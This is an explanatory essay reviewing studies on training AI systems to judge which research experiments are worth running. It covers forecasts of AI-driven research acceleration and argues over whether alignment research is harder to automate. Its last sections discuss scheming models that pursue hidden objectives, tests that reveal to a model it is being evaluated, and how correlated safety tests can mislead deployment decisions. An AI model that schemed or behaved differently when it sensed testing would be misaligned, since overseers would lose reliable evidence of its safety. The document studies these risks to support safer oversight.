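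The experts agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance. On average, 75% of them sided with the majority, compared with 69% for five people tossing coins. Wen and colleagues also picked out the most accurate expert on each topic, and this group scored 60%, two pairs behind the system. However, they chose these experts after seeing the answers. The luckiest of five people tossing coins over nine pairs would get about 69% right on average, so the 60% is no evidence that some experts had better taste. The experiment shows that people find these judgements hard to make from short summaries, but 45 pairs are too few to show how far ahead the system is.

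Published papers also leave out many ideas that failed, so Wen and colleagues tested the system on 33 unpublished ideas, each paired with a standard method. Other researchers had already carried out the ideas, spending an average of 103 hours on each. The system judged 21 of the 33 correctly, which is encouraging but could be luck.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) also uses outcomes as labels. Its 11,488 pairs of ideas come from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their scores on a standard test. Fine-tuning raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, from 20% to 77%, while GPT-5 scored 61% without fine-tuning. This task therefore doesn't require an expensive model.

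Later methods usually score higher on a leaderboard, though, so a model that can guess an idea's age from its wording could do well without judging the idea. Mule and colleagues found that almost all their trained models favoured newer ideas on the easiest pairs. One version often justified its choice by calling an idea "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. That version still scored 67% on Wen and colleagues' test set, so some of what it learned worked beyond its own leaderboards.

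### Training on other people's approval

Experimental outcomes are hard to collect in large numbers, and many kinds of research have no agreed score. An AI system could instead learn from how other researchers responded to the work.

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built about 720,000 pairs of papers, matched by field and period, and trained models to pick the more-cited paper in each pair from the titles and abstracts. Their best model's accuracy rose from 70% to 83%, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4's 82%. It also became better at predicting reviewers' scores and online attention. Citations, review scores and online attention are all forms of approval, and Tong and colleagues didn't test whether the model could predict an experiment's result.

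The model still improved when Tong and colleagues compared papers linked to the same academic or papers on similar topics, so it wasn't simply picking famous authors.

Some of this judgement carried over between fields. Tong and colleagues trained a second set of models only on computer science papers. Their best model from the main experiment had gained 16.8 points in physics, but the version trained only on computer science gained 6.5. The strongest model in the second set, built from an older open-weight model, gained 18.8 points in physics, close to the 19.1 it gained when the training included physics papers. Papers may become popular for similar reasons across fields, even if the reasons an experiment is informative differ.

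Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained models on editorial decisions. They rewrote published articles as short research pitches, and the models learned to predict which of four tiers of journal had accepted each article. In management research, their best model placed 59% of 120 pitches correctly. A panel of 48 journal editors and editorial board members placed 42% correctly by majority vote, excluding ties. Random guessing would give 25%.

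These labels also measure approval. The pitches left out methods and results, so the models were judging research questions rather than experiments. Judging questions is closer to strategic taste than tactical taste.

| Training study | Label | Type | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Wins on more tests | Outcome | 52% | 77% |
| Mule and colleagues | Higher leaderboard score | Outcome | 20% | 77% |
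| Tong and colleagues | More citations | Approval | 70% | 83% |
| Gong and colleagues, management only | Tier of journal | Approval | About 25% | 59% |

The scores aren't comparable between rows because the tasks differ in difficulty. The first three studies used the same rule about changing the order, which can make fine-tuning look more effective than it is. One of Tong and colleagues' smallest models rose from 5% to 62%. Because 5% is far worse than tossing coins, much of that gain must have come from answering consistently when the order changed.

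Greenblatt's proposal also requires models to estimate their own uncertainty accurately. Gong and colleagues found that their trained models were more confident when they were right. On the tenth of pitches where they were most confident, the models averaged about 95% accuracy across eight fields. GPT-5.5, which had no such training, was severely overconfident. If training on experimental outcomes has the same effect, models could become better at identifying informative experiments as well as predicting scores.

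### Does trained judgement go out of date?

A model with fixed weights forgets nothing, but its taste can still become obsolete. Wen and colleagues' results offer weak evidence of this. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5, whose knowledge stops in September 2021, on the same 6,000 pairs, it improved only from 45.0% to 53.7%, a gain of 9 points compared with 25 for GPT-4.1. Its pretraining data lacked nearly three years of AI research, so many of the methods in the pairs would have been unfamiliar.

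But GPT-3.5 is also a much weaker model, and Wen and colleagues suspect that both factors contributed. Capability can make a large difference by itself. When Tong and colleagues gave the same training to five sizes of Qwen2.5, scores ranged from 62% for the smallest model to 82% for the largest. The five models came out together, so differences in cut-off probably explain little of this gap, which is almost as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 after fine-tuning.

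Tong and colleagues also tested their models on papers from 2025, after the training papers ended. Most of the models built on Qwen2.5, which dates from 2024, did worse on the newer papers. Those built on Qwen3 versions from mid-2025 did not:

| Model before training | Papers up to 2024 | Papers from 2025 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 72.8% | 65.9% | −6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.6% | 68.8% | −7.8 |
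| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.9% | 72.5% | −7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.5% | 73.9% | −7.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.3% | 80.9% | +3.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 82.7% | 83.1% | +0.4 |

The 2025 test can't simply have been harder, or the Qwen3 models would have done worse too. All the models were trained on the same labels, so the difference must come from how they differed before that training. More recent background knowledge is a natural explanation, but Qwen3 may just be better at applying its training to new material. The smallest Qwen2.5 and the older Llama 3.1 scored slightly higher on the newer papers, though both did poorly on both tests, so their scores had less room to fall.

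Training on old labels may also make a model's taste outdated. Gong and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, one on journal decisions from 2015 to 2020 and the other on recent ones, and tested both on articles published after June 2025. The first scored 46.7% and the second 58.3%. Since both copies had the same background knowledge, this is the most direct evidence among these studies on how taste ages.

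The two copies' scores also give a rough half-life. Guessing would score 25%, which the recent copy beat by 33.3 points and the older copy by 21.7. If five extra years of age explain the whole difference, the older copy lost 35% of its skill over those years, which implies a half-life of about eight years. But with only 120 pitches, the true half-life could be less than three years, or there could be no ageing at all. The older copy also had a quarter fewer training examples, which may explain some of the difference.

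Much of the loss seems to have come from changing standards. The older copy put about 50% too many pitches in the top tier, which Gong and colleagues attribute to journals becoming more selective. It might still have ranked the pitches fairly well, which is all a team needs if it only wants the best of several ideas, but Gong and colleagues advise retraining such models periodically. Sourbut expects taste to depreciate faster in AI than in steadier fields, so eight years would probably be too long for AI research even if it were right for management.

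Mule and colleagues' results are less useful for judging whether taste stays current. Their main test used ideas from the same years as the training data. They also tested the models on 705 pairs from 2024 onwards, where the better-trained versions of Qwen3 scored only 41% to 49%. But these pairs came from different areas of AI, such as speech synthesis, a different model wrote their descriptions, and some were more closely matched than those in the main test. Any of these changes could have lowered the scores even if the models' judgement had not become outdated. GPT-5's score also fell, from 61% to 46%, which suggests that the test was harder.

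### Updating a model with recent experiments

A team can also update a model's judgement without retraining it. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) put records of past experiments in the prompt and asked Claude Opus 5 to predict how much each new change would help. They used nine research set-ups, each with a fixed starting system and a measure of success. Most involved training small language models. The models that Bansal and colleagues tested had no such records.

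With records from the same set-up, the average rank correlation between predictions and results rose from 0.51 to 0.77. Even 34 records helped, raising the correlation from 0.48 to 0.62 for a model learning to write code by trial and error. The records also helped Opus 5 choose experiments. When it had to pick three changes out of 16, the gain it lost by missing the best change was 58% smaller on average with the records.

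In one set-up, Wang and colleagues tested whether records helped more than extra reasoning or a better model. Increasing Opus 5's reasoning from the lowest setting to the highest raised the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest setting raised it to 0.89. Among the 13 models they tested, the weakest with records beat the strongest without them. This supports Sourbut's view that experience of experiments matters more than deliberation, at least where the records are closely relevant.

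Records from other set-ups helped less. They raised the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73 across five ways of training small language models, so some experience transfers when conditions change. The averages from the two tests cover different set-ups, but in the one set-up that appeared in both, records from other set-ups gave about half the gain that its own records did.

One of Wang and colleagues' examples shows how a lesson can become obsolete while remaining true. Muon is a method for adjusting a model's internal numbers during training. In most of the records from other set-ups, switching to a version of Muon had improved the results. A simple statistical method that looks for similar past experiments therefore predicted that another version of Muon would help a model called Nanochat. But Nanochat already had the usual benefit of Muon because it used an earlier version, and the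 new one made it worse. Opus 5 predicted the loss almost exactly without any records, presumably because it accounted for what the starting system already contained.

The same thing happens when a field adopts its own discoveries. Once every team uses Muon, knowing that it helps no longer leads to a useful experiment. But Wang and colleagues kept each starting system fixed, so their results show that records help without showing how soon they stop helping.

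Other work suggests that models can update their judgement from recent results. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), two models repeatedly changed a set of training data and predicted the score before each run. Their predictions became more accurate after the first few results, although later changes may have been smaller and easier to predict. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) cites a study by Jansen and colleagues in which theories distilled from published papers predicted later results better than a model's internal knowledge alone. Written summaries can therefore convey some useful judgement too.

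### Cheap retraining and expensive experiments

Whatever one copy of a model learns can be passed on to every other copy, and retraining can be cheap. Gong and colleagues paid about $10 per field to fine-tune the smallest OpenAI model they used. A company could afford to do this every week, which would leave the model's taste little time to go out of date between updates.

However, retraining helps only if there are new results to learn from. Wang and colleagues' 2,653 records took about 172,000 hours to produce on H100s, a type of processor common in AI research. That is an average of 65 hours per record, with a range of 16 to about 400 across set-ups, all of which used models far smaller than the leading ones. If taste learned from small experiments doesn't transfer to large ones, a company would need records from large training runs, and it can afford only a few of those.

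*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a similar objection to forecasts of very rapid AI progress. Sceptics say that advances depend on experiments close in size to the largest training runs, and that better algorithms don't let a company run more of those. The essay replies that such experiments have become rarer over the past decade, because training runs have grown much faster than the supply of computing power, yet algorithms have kept improving. Researchers must therefore have learned a good deal from smaller experiments, and AI systems could presumably do the same. But researchers may have done so partly by working out which small results to trust, and nobody knows how well a model would learn that skill from records of small experiments alone.

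AI companies run experiments anyway, so saving a description of each one adds little expense. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping records of failures too. Companies with large private archives could therefore train better taste into their models than outside researchers can. Public sources of records can also disappear, as the website Papers with Code did shortly after Mule and colleagues collected their data from it.

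Some labels also arrive slowly. Papers take time to collect citations, so a model trained on citations always learns from somewhat old research. Journal decisions can take months. Outcome labels are closer to what an experiment showed, and they are also better for keeping taste current, because a benchmark score is available as soon as the experiment ends.

Copies of an AI system that share everything they learn also make the same mistakes. Human researchers disagree, so one may try an idea that the others have wrongly dismissed, but identical copies would all reject it. A company could guard against this by running some rejected experiments chosen at random, though many would be wasted.

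### How to measure a half-life

A fair test would start with a model whose pretraining and fine-tuning data both end at a known date. Every three months, researchers would ask it to predict the results of new experiments. They would compare its predictions with those of an otherwise identical model, trained on the same number of examples but with results up to the start of that quarter.

The original model has to be compared with an up-to-date one because experiments may become harder to predict. Suppose guessing gives 50% and the original model scores 75% at first. A year later, it scores 60% on new experiments, while the up-to-date model scores 70%. The original model is now 10 points better than guessing and the up-to-date one is 20 points better, so half of the original model's skill has gone out of date and its half-life is one year. Without the up-to-date model, the researchers would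 see only that the original model's margin over guessing had fallen from 25 points to 10, and would conclude that it had lost 60% of its skill.

Training two further models, one with old background knowledge and recent labels and the other with the reverse, would show which part of taste ages faster. Training so many models from scratch would be too expensive at the largest sizes but feasible at small ones.

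If the half-life were two years, a model that began at 77% would score about 69% after one year on equally difficult pairs. Reliably detecting a fall of that size would take roughly 500 pairs, far more than 120. The researchers would also have to choose the experiments without the model's help, so that the test included ideas the model would have rejected.

Researchers should measure the decline in taste against progress in the field as well as in months, since taste goes out of date faster when the field advances faster. They could measure that progress, for example, by how much less computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability.

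In a fuller version of the test, each model would choose which experiments to run on a fixed budget, and the researchers would use the results to make a decision, such as which training method to adopt. The model whose experiments led to better decisions would have better taste, even if it predicted fewer of the scores correctly.

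## How much could better taste speed up AI research?

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* is one of the most detailed attempts to estimate how much faster AI research would go if AI systems acquired good research taste and kept it current. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and two colleagues at the AI Futures Project published it in December 2025 to forecast when AI systems will automate AI research and how quickly they will improve after that. The forecasters expect further progress to depend mainly on taste once AI systems have automated coding.

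In the model, research effort is taste multiplied by experiment throughput, much as in Sourbut's account. Throughput depends on coding labour and computing power, and neither can fully replace the other. When coding labour is abundant, the company is short of processors, and faster coding helps less and less. Better taste still helps because it makes each processor-hour more valuable.

### How the model measures taste

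The forecasters set the median human researcher's taste at 1 and model taste across researchers as lognormal, so each standard deviation above the median multiplies it by the same factor. They give a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations above the median, a taste of 3.7, which makes that factor about 1.5.

An AI system's taste depends on its effective compute, which is the computing power a company would need to train an equally capable system with today's methods. If a company uses four times as much computing power as today, and its training methods have become five times as efficient, its effective compute has grown 20-fold. Taste rises as a power of this quantity:

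AI taste = constant × (effective compute)^m

Lifland's median value for m is about 0.25, so ten times the effective compute multiplies taste by about 1.8. A system with the median researcher's taste would need roughly 200 times as much effective compute to match a researcher at the 99.9th percentile. AI systems replace the people whose taste is worse than theirs, and the company's taste is the average across the remaining people and the AI systems.

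### When better taste feeds on itself

Better taste leads to better training methods, which raise effective compute, which improves taste again. But each improvement also uses up some of the easier ideas. Suppose AI systems do all of a company's research, while its computing power and the number of experiments stay fixed. If A is the efficiency of its training methods, then

growth rate of A = constant × A^(m − β)

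where β measures how quickly further gains get harder. If m is larger than β, progress keeps accelerating through taste alone until it approaches some physical limit. The forecasters call this a taste-only singularity.

Lifland's median values are 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β. Each doubling of efficiency therefore improves taste by 19%, but the next doubling of efficiency requires 24% more research effort, so it takes slightly longer. Taste doubles about once every four doublings of efficiency, and each doubling of taste takes 20% longer than the one before.

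If the first doubling of taste took a year, the first five would take 7.4 years. The forecasters' previous model, which they built for a scenario called AI 2027, was more aggressive. In that model, each doubling of research speed took about 70% as long as the last, so if the first took a year, the first five would take 2.8 years.

Lifland ran many simulations with different values for the uncertain parameters. Progress accelerated through taste alone in 38% of them, and in 17% the acceleration was at least as strong as in the older model. These percentages depend on the ranges Lifland thought plausible, so they measure one forecaster's uncertainty.

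Progress can also be fast without a taste-only singularity, because computing power keeps growing and coding keeps improving. In the median run, AI systems take five years to get from fully automated coding to superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks).

### Where the numbers come from

The forecasters' rule for human taste also applies to AI systems far beyond the human range:

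| Standard deviations above the median | Taste |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 |
| 3.1 | 3.7 |
| 6.2 | 13.7 |
| 9 | 45 |

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, questioned this extrapolation in the forum discussion. Kwa had no idea whether someone 9 standard deviations above the median could find research ideas that much better. Nobody can check, since under a normal distribution only about one person in nine quintillion would be that able.

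The forecasters replied that the model also caps taste, so taste grows a little more slowly than the rule implies. For the human range, they cited a survey of 12 people, whose answers imply that a standard deviation near the top of the profession adds about as much taste as one nearer the middle, as the rule requires. They advised taking this with "a huge grain of salt". Even a much larger survey about human researchers would provide little evidence about AI systems with a taste of 45.

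The estimate of how quickly AI taste improves is also indirect. The forecasters looked at how fast AI systems had passed through the human range on various other measures and assumed that taste would behave similarly. Kwa found that the forecast time from automated coding to superintelligence is very sensitive to this estimate.

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project brought forward its forecasts for automated coding, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) revised the estimates of taste. Lifland's estimate of the rate at which AI taste improves rose from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale, and the estimate for a top human researcher's taste rose from 3.7 to 4. Kokotajlo used 3 and 4, and their colleague Brendan Halstead used 2.69 and 4.35.

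Lifland and Halstead drew on a then-unpublished evaluation by P-Zero Research for their values. According to Halstead, its preliminary results showed Claude Opus 5 matching "expert humans" on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. This was much earlier than the model had predicted. In December 2025, Kokotajlo had found that, under his own settings, AI systems would match the median AI company researcher's taste around May 2030.

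The P-Zero tasks may cover only the easier part of taste, since METR's staff still rated AI-designed evaluations as borderline at best. A single result shows only how good AI taste is at one time, so researchers would have to give the same test to several generations of models to estimate how fast it is improving.

The August update also includes the time it takes to train a new model with a better training method, which makes very fast progress less likely. In the earlier version, a better method improved the company's AI immediately.

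### A second estimate

Tom Davidson, who also models the automation of AI research, estimates the value of more capable researchers differently. Davidson starts with how much a small increase in ability speeds up research today, then asks how many extra researchers of the original ability would have the same effect. In one illustration, a rise of one standard deviation in ability is worth three times as many researchers, which speeds up progress by a factor of 1.5. Davidson assumes that every further standard deviation has the same effect.

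Davidson's main estimates imply that ten times the effective compute makes researchers' progress four times as fast. Davidson checked this against a survey in which AI company researchers estimated how much faster a laboratory staffed by top experts would progress. Combined with Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of how much effective compute separates weaker experts from stronger ones, the survey results first gave a factor of only 1.5. A reader noticed that Davidson had compared the top experts with a laboratory's actual staff, who already include some excellent people. Because every copy of an AI system improves at once, the right comparison is with a laboratory of median researchers. In the survey, the gain over median researchers was 6.25-fold, compared with 2.5-fold over actual staff, and using the larger figure raised Davidson's result to 2.2.

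At Lifland's median β, improvements in taste alone make progress accelerate if ten times the effective compute multiplies taste by more than about 2.1. The figures below are rough conversions of the three forecasters' published values and keep all of Lifland's other December settings.

| Estimate | Gain from ten times the effective compute |
|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 1.8 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 1.9 |
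| Halstead, August 2026 | 2.3 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 2.4 |
| Davidson, from the survey | 2.2 |
| Davidson, main estimate | 4 |
| Needed for acceleration through taste alone | 2.1 |

Most of these estimates are so close to the threshold that a small change could move them across it. They are also less independent than they look, because Davidson and the AI Futures forecasters both assume that each standard deviation of ability multiplies output by a constant factor. Davidson's figures also include everything that makes a researcher more productive, such as thinking faster or writing better code, so they probably overstate the gain from taste.

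Another reader objected that perhaps no number of ordinary researchers could match one superintelligent researcher. Davidson agreed that literal copies couldn't keep adding to progress without limit, but hoped that two unrealistic assumptions, that ability can be converted into copies and that more copies always help, would roughly cancel out. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why copies are a poor unit of measurement. Two research teams doing the same work learn hardly more than one team would, whereas a duplicate factory doubles output.

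The reader also argued that returns to ability could increase beyond the human range. The most capable researcher in history would start with many ideas that were easy for it but nearly impossible for everyone before it. Davidson found this interesting and suggested checking whether the gap between the tenth-best researcher and the best is larger than expected. That would replace some of the speculation with data, though only from within the human range.

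### When capability jumps but experiments don't

In the AI Futures Model, taste follows from capability and never depreciates. This differs most clearly from Sourbut's view of taste as a stock when a company's AI system suddenly becomes more capable but the company's computing power for experiments stays the same.

Suppose a new training method raises the company's effective compute tenfold overnight. Under Lifland's December settings, the new system's taste is immediately 1.8 times as good, so the same processors produce 1.8 times as much research effort. The gain lasts and speeds up progress towards the next improvement.

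On the stock view, the new system has seen no more experiments than the old one, so at first it is no better at judging which experiments are informative. It may learn more from each new experiment, but a settled stock of taste grows only with the square root of sample efficiency, so the system would have to learn about three times as much from each one to get the same 1.8-fold gain.

| Assumption | Taste on the first day | Taste once it settles |
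|---|---|---|
| Taste follows capability | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Stock view, learning no faster | 1 | 1 |
| Stock view, learning twice as much per experiment | 1 | 1.4 |
| Stock view, learning three times as much | 1 | 1.7 |

The experiments described earlier give each side some support. In Bansal and colleagues' study, stronger models predicted results better than weaker ones even without records of similar experiments, so capability seems to bring some taste. But in one of Wang and colleagues' set-ups, providing such records helped more than using a better model. A forecaster could reasonably model taste as rising with capability and falling as the frontier moves.

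Even a small loss of that kind would matter. Suppose each doubling of training efficiency makes 5% of a system's taste obsolete (about 16% per tenfold improvement), after accounting for what it relearns from new experiments. In Lifland's median case from December, each doubling of taste would then take about 75% longer than the last, instead of 20%. Kokotajlo's August figure would fall from 2.4 to 2.0, just below the threshold, and only Davidson's main estimate would stay above it.

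This calculation may count some depreciation twice. If the forecasters' value for β reflects how much harder research became in the past, some of that apparent difficulty may have come from researchers' taste going out of date as the frontier moved. But people had years to relearn between major changes. If AI systems moved the frontier much faster, with no more processors for experiments, they might relearn less between changes.

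### Who steers, and who learns faster

Kwa also doubted that a company's taste is the average of its researchers' taste, because the best people can set the direction for everyone else. In the model, an AI system with a taste of 2 replaces about 95% of a company's researchers and raises the company's average from 1.1 to about 2. But if a research director with a taste of 3.7 already chooses all the important experiments, the AI system would not improve those choices until its taste exceeded the director's.

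The forecasters accepted that averaging people's taste was a simplification. They had meant to try another way of combining it but ran out of time. A more realistic model would need to track how much computing power each person or AI system controls, which they expected to be complicated. They also hadn't modelled how people and AI systems might complement each other, for example if a director chose the research questions and an AI system designed the experiments.

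Another participant argued that human taste should be improving faster too, because coding agents let researchers run more experiments and so get quicker feedback on their choices. The model leaves this out, because it assumes that AI taste depends on effective compute and that the distribution of human taste stays fixed.

Coding agents may have only a modest effect. They save people's time but don't add processors, so a company that already keeps its machines busy can't run many more experiments of the same size. If taste is a stock that depreciates, extra experiments also make some of the researchers' existing taste obsolete by moving the frontier. People gain most if coding agents help them record predictions and analyse results properly, because they would learn more from each experiment.

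### Does incremental progress need taste?

Anthropic argues that AI research could speed up greatly even if its Claude models never acquire good taste. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at this. If people spent their time on setting directions, which is a small share of the work, each could steer far more research.

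Amdahl's law, which Anthropic also discusses, limits this gain because the parts of a process that haven't sped up cap how fast the whole can go. If choosing directions takes 5% of a project's time and AI systems do everything else ten times as fast, the project goes about seven times as fast. Even if everything else took no time, the project would go only 20 times as fast.

Computing power also limits the pace of research, since an experiment that takes a week to run still takes a week if Claude writes the code in a minute. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* describes a standard economic formula for combining labour with computing power. Under one common setting of the formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold if computing power stayed fixed.

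That formula treats better researchers as extra labour, so the limit applies to their taste too. The AI Futures Model applies the limit to experiment throughput and then multiplies the result by taste, so a company that has reached the limit could still double its progress by choosing experiments that are twice as informative. The second treatment seems closer to how research works, because a good choice can make a large experiment unnecessary. Kwa adds that a superhuman researcher might learn to run each experiment with less computing power.

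METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives Anthropic's argument some support. Kwa's model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and doesn't represent taste separately. In the median simulation, AI systems still automate 99% of AI research in 2032, and in most simulations research output rises 300-fold to 3,000-fold by 2035. However, Kwa assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. If computing power stays fixed and the other parameters are set to the middle of Kwa's ranges, automating 99% of the work speeds up research less than threefold. In the AI Futures Model, giving a whole company the taste of its best researchers would speed it up about 3.4 times.

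Kwa intended the simpler model to forecast when AI systems will automate research, and warns that superhuman taste could make later progress much faster than the model predicts. A company can therefore automate most research tasks without much taste, but taste still has a large effect on how fast progress is afterwards.

Anthropic's description of everyday research also weakens its own argument. The company says this work is largely a chain of decisions about the next step, and reports that its staff now have far more new ideas than they can pursue. Incremental progress may need little strategic taste, since the overall direction is already clear, but it takes tactical taste to decide which fault to investigate and which of many plausible fixes should get computing time. The agent that Foster and colleagues tested did only incremental work on programs with a clear score, yet better choices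 let it reach the same result about 1.6 times as fast.

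## Why might safety research judgement transfer less well?

Most of the experiments described so far tested AI systems on capabilities research, which aims to make AI more capable or efficient. Safety research aims to understand and reduce AI's risks. If AI systems learn to choose good capabilities experiments long before they learn to choose good safety experiments, the risks could grow faster than anyone learns to manage them. People who worry about this often treat three claims as one: that taste for safety research takes longer to acquire, that it becomes obsolete sooner, and that taste for capabilities research doesn't carry over to it.

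Each could be true without the others, and their effects would differ in size. In the model of taste as a stock, poor transfer alone would delay an AI system once, when it turned to safety research, by 3.5 steps if none of its taste carried over and by 1.4 if half did. Slow learning would cause a larger delay in the long run. If each safety experiment taught half as much as a capabilities experiment, the stock would settle at 7.1 instead of 10, and research would be 29% slower indefinitely. The team would be 3.5 steps behind after one year and 7 after two. Research would slow by the same amount if taste lost twice as much of its value with each step of the frontier.

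### Questions without a score

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, makes the most detailed case that safety research is harder to hand over to AI. It focuses on alignment research, the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. The paper considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to work out whether the next is safe, and argues that the plan could go badly wrong even if the agents don't sabotage the research.

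Bowkis and colleagues base their argument on a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Experts can agree on whether someone has done a crisp task correctly, such as proving a theorem. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, though it may still be easy to check. For example, anyone can recognise a picture of a bus, even though nobody can say exactly what makes it one. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically wrong, which they call "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks".

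Alignment research may contain more questions that researchers can't test directly than capabilities research does. A capabilities team can train a model, test it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. An alignment team wants to know whether a model would do harm once people rely on it, and can't safely find out by letting it try. So it measures something related, such as how honestly the model answers test questions, and then has to judge what the result implies about the model's behaviour elsewhere.

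This is a problem for training taste into a model using experimental results, as Greenblatt proposed. Bowkis and colleagues discuss a similar proposal, in which a model learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests in the hope that it will learn to design better ones. The training can be no better than the tests, so if they miss some kind of dishonesty, a model could predict every result correctly and still be unable to identify an experiment that would reveal it.

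Training on human approval rewards research that looks right to reviewers, so the remaining errors are mostly ones reviewers don't notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that puts the word "scheming" in a test file's name, which reveals to the model being tested that it is in a test.

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, thinks much of the field is easier to measure than this suggests. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike points out that researchers already have scores for several important problems, such as how well a strong model learns from a weaker one's supervision, or how often an AI auditor succeeds in provoking a model into misbehaving. Where no score exists, Leike suggests writing a detailed marking scheme and refining it until it is hard to cheat.

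Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, answer Bowkis and colleagues in a similar way. Their agents worked on failures that public benchmarks already measure, so benchmark scores showed whether a fix worked without relying on a fallible reviewer. That removes one source of error, but people still have to judge whether the benchmark measures the right thing. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* acknowledges that even the study's open-ended audits are only proxies for misbehaviour in real use.

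Leike also concedes that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, even though much of its research on supervising advanced AI focused on them. The team's best guess was that reasoning didn't help with the fuzzy tasks for which it had correct answers, so its methods had nothing to improve. A lack of good practice problems may therefore be part of the difficulty.

Capabilities research has fuzzy questions too. Carlsmith (2025) says in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that capabilities research, like other sciences, takes creativity, interpretation and research taste, and isn't just a matter of trying things until a number goes up. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, says that real progress in research becomes clear only in retrospect, so people end up optimising for productivity, which they can see. Even with a good benchmark, a capabilities team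 may be unable to tell whether it has spent the year on the right problem.

### Answers that come late or never

A team that can't score an idea today may still learn from later results whether it was good. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), Charlie Griffin of the AI Security Institute argues that this later feedback is the biggest difference between capabilities and safety research. Nobody can tell immediately whether a capabilities idea is good, but if it is, models trained with it will eventually do better on benchmarks or earn more money. The feedback may be slow and noisy, but the worst outcome for the team is usually a wasted training run.

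Griffin describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Someone training an AI to make money could let it trade with pretend money, then trade with real money, and finally run a company. Each step is riskier and more informative than the one before, and a reckless company could get useful feedback even from the final step. In alignment, the direct test of whether a superintelligent AI is safe is to build it and see, and a bad result could be catastrophic. Safer tests use weaker models or rely on whether the research looks good to people, and nobody knows how well either predicts whether a superintelligent AI would be safe.

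Kahneman and Klein's conditions for sound intuition include quick, clear feedback. Safety research often lacks this, which is a reason to expect safety taste to develop slowly in both AI systems and human researchers. Human safety researchers may therefore have less taste to pass on to AI systems than capabilities researchers do, and the difference would be hard to detect.

Carlsmith replies that AI systems don't have to learn the hardest kind of research first. He divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" research, they check whether a score improved. In normal science, they can test an interpretation with further experiments or check the mathematics. In conceptual research, such as working out which dangers a future system might pose, they can only think and argue. Philosophers and forecasters of the distant future work the same way and have a poor record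 of reaching agreement.

A good deal of alignment research is normal science, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating it. Alignment researchers have far better access to the models they study than neuroscientists have to brains, since they can look inside the models and repeat experiments in minutes. He proposes automating this work first and using it to find better ways of judging conceptual research. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields can use the AI's help to work out which answers are right. If they can, the same method might help people judge alignment arguments they couldn't judge alone.

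Bowkis and colleagues doubt that such methods will be enough. Most of these methods break a hard question into easier ones, but some of the easier ones still require judgement, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately corrupted model reveals about an ordinary one. Someone then has to combine the answers, which is hard when they may all be wrong for the same reason. A physicist who checks a string theory result is also comparing it with an answer somebody already has. Carlsmith's plan would still produce a great deal of useful safety research if it stalled at that point.

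Another of Leike's reasons for optimism is that people don't need to align a superintelligence themselves. They only need to build an AI that matches them at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. Since its work would be at a human level and in their own field, they could read and check it. But Leike also describes today's alignment work as "on easy mode", because people can still understand what the models produce. The taste researchers acquire now may not carry over to models whose output they can't understand, and they would find out only after that change had happened.

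### From many findings to one decision

Before a company deploys a new model, someone has to combine all the evidence into a judgement about whether it is safe. Bowkis and colleagues call this an "overall safety assessment". In their plan, it is an estimate of the probability that the next generation of agents is scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden objective. They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if every finding behind it is correct.

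They give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that a model isn't scheming. The evidence looks strong if the papers are independent, but all ten might rely on the same theory of why AI assistants behave as they do. They give no figures, so suppose the chance of scheming is 20% before any tests. A safe model passes all ten tests, and a scheming one has a 50% chance of passing each. If the tests are independent and the model passes all ten, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.02%.

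Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case even a scheming model would pass every test. After ten passes, the chance of scheming is 2.5%, about 100 times as high:

| Evidence | Chance that the model is scheming |
|---|---|
| Before any tests | 20% |
| Ten passes, independent tests | 0.02% |
| Ten passes, shared theory might be wrong | 2.5% |
| A hundred passes, shared theory might be wrong | 2.4% |
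| Ten passes, shared theory confirmed | 0.02% |
| Ten passes, shared theory refuted | 20% |

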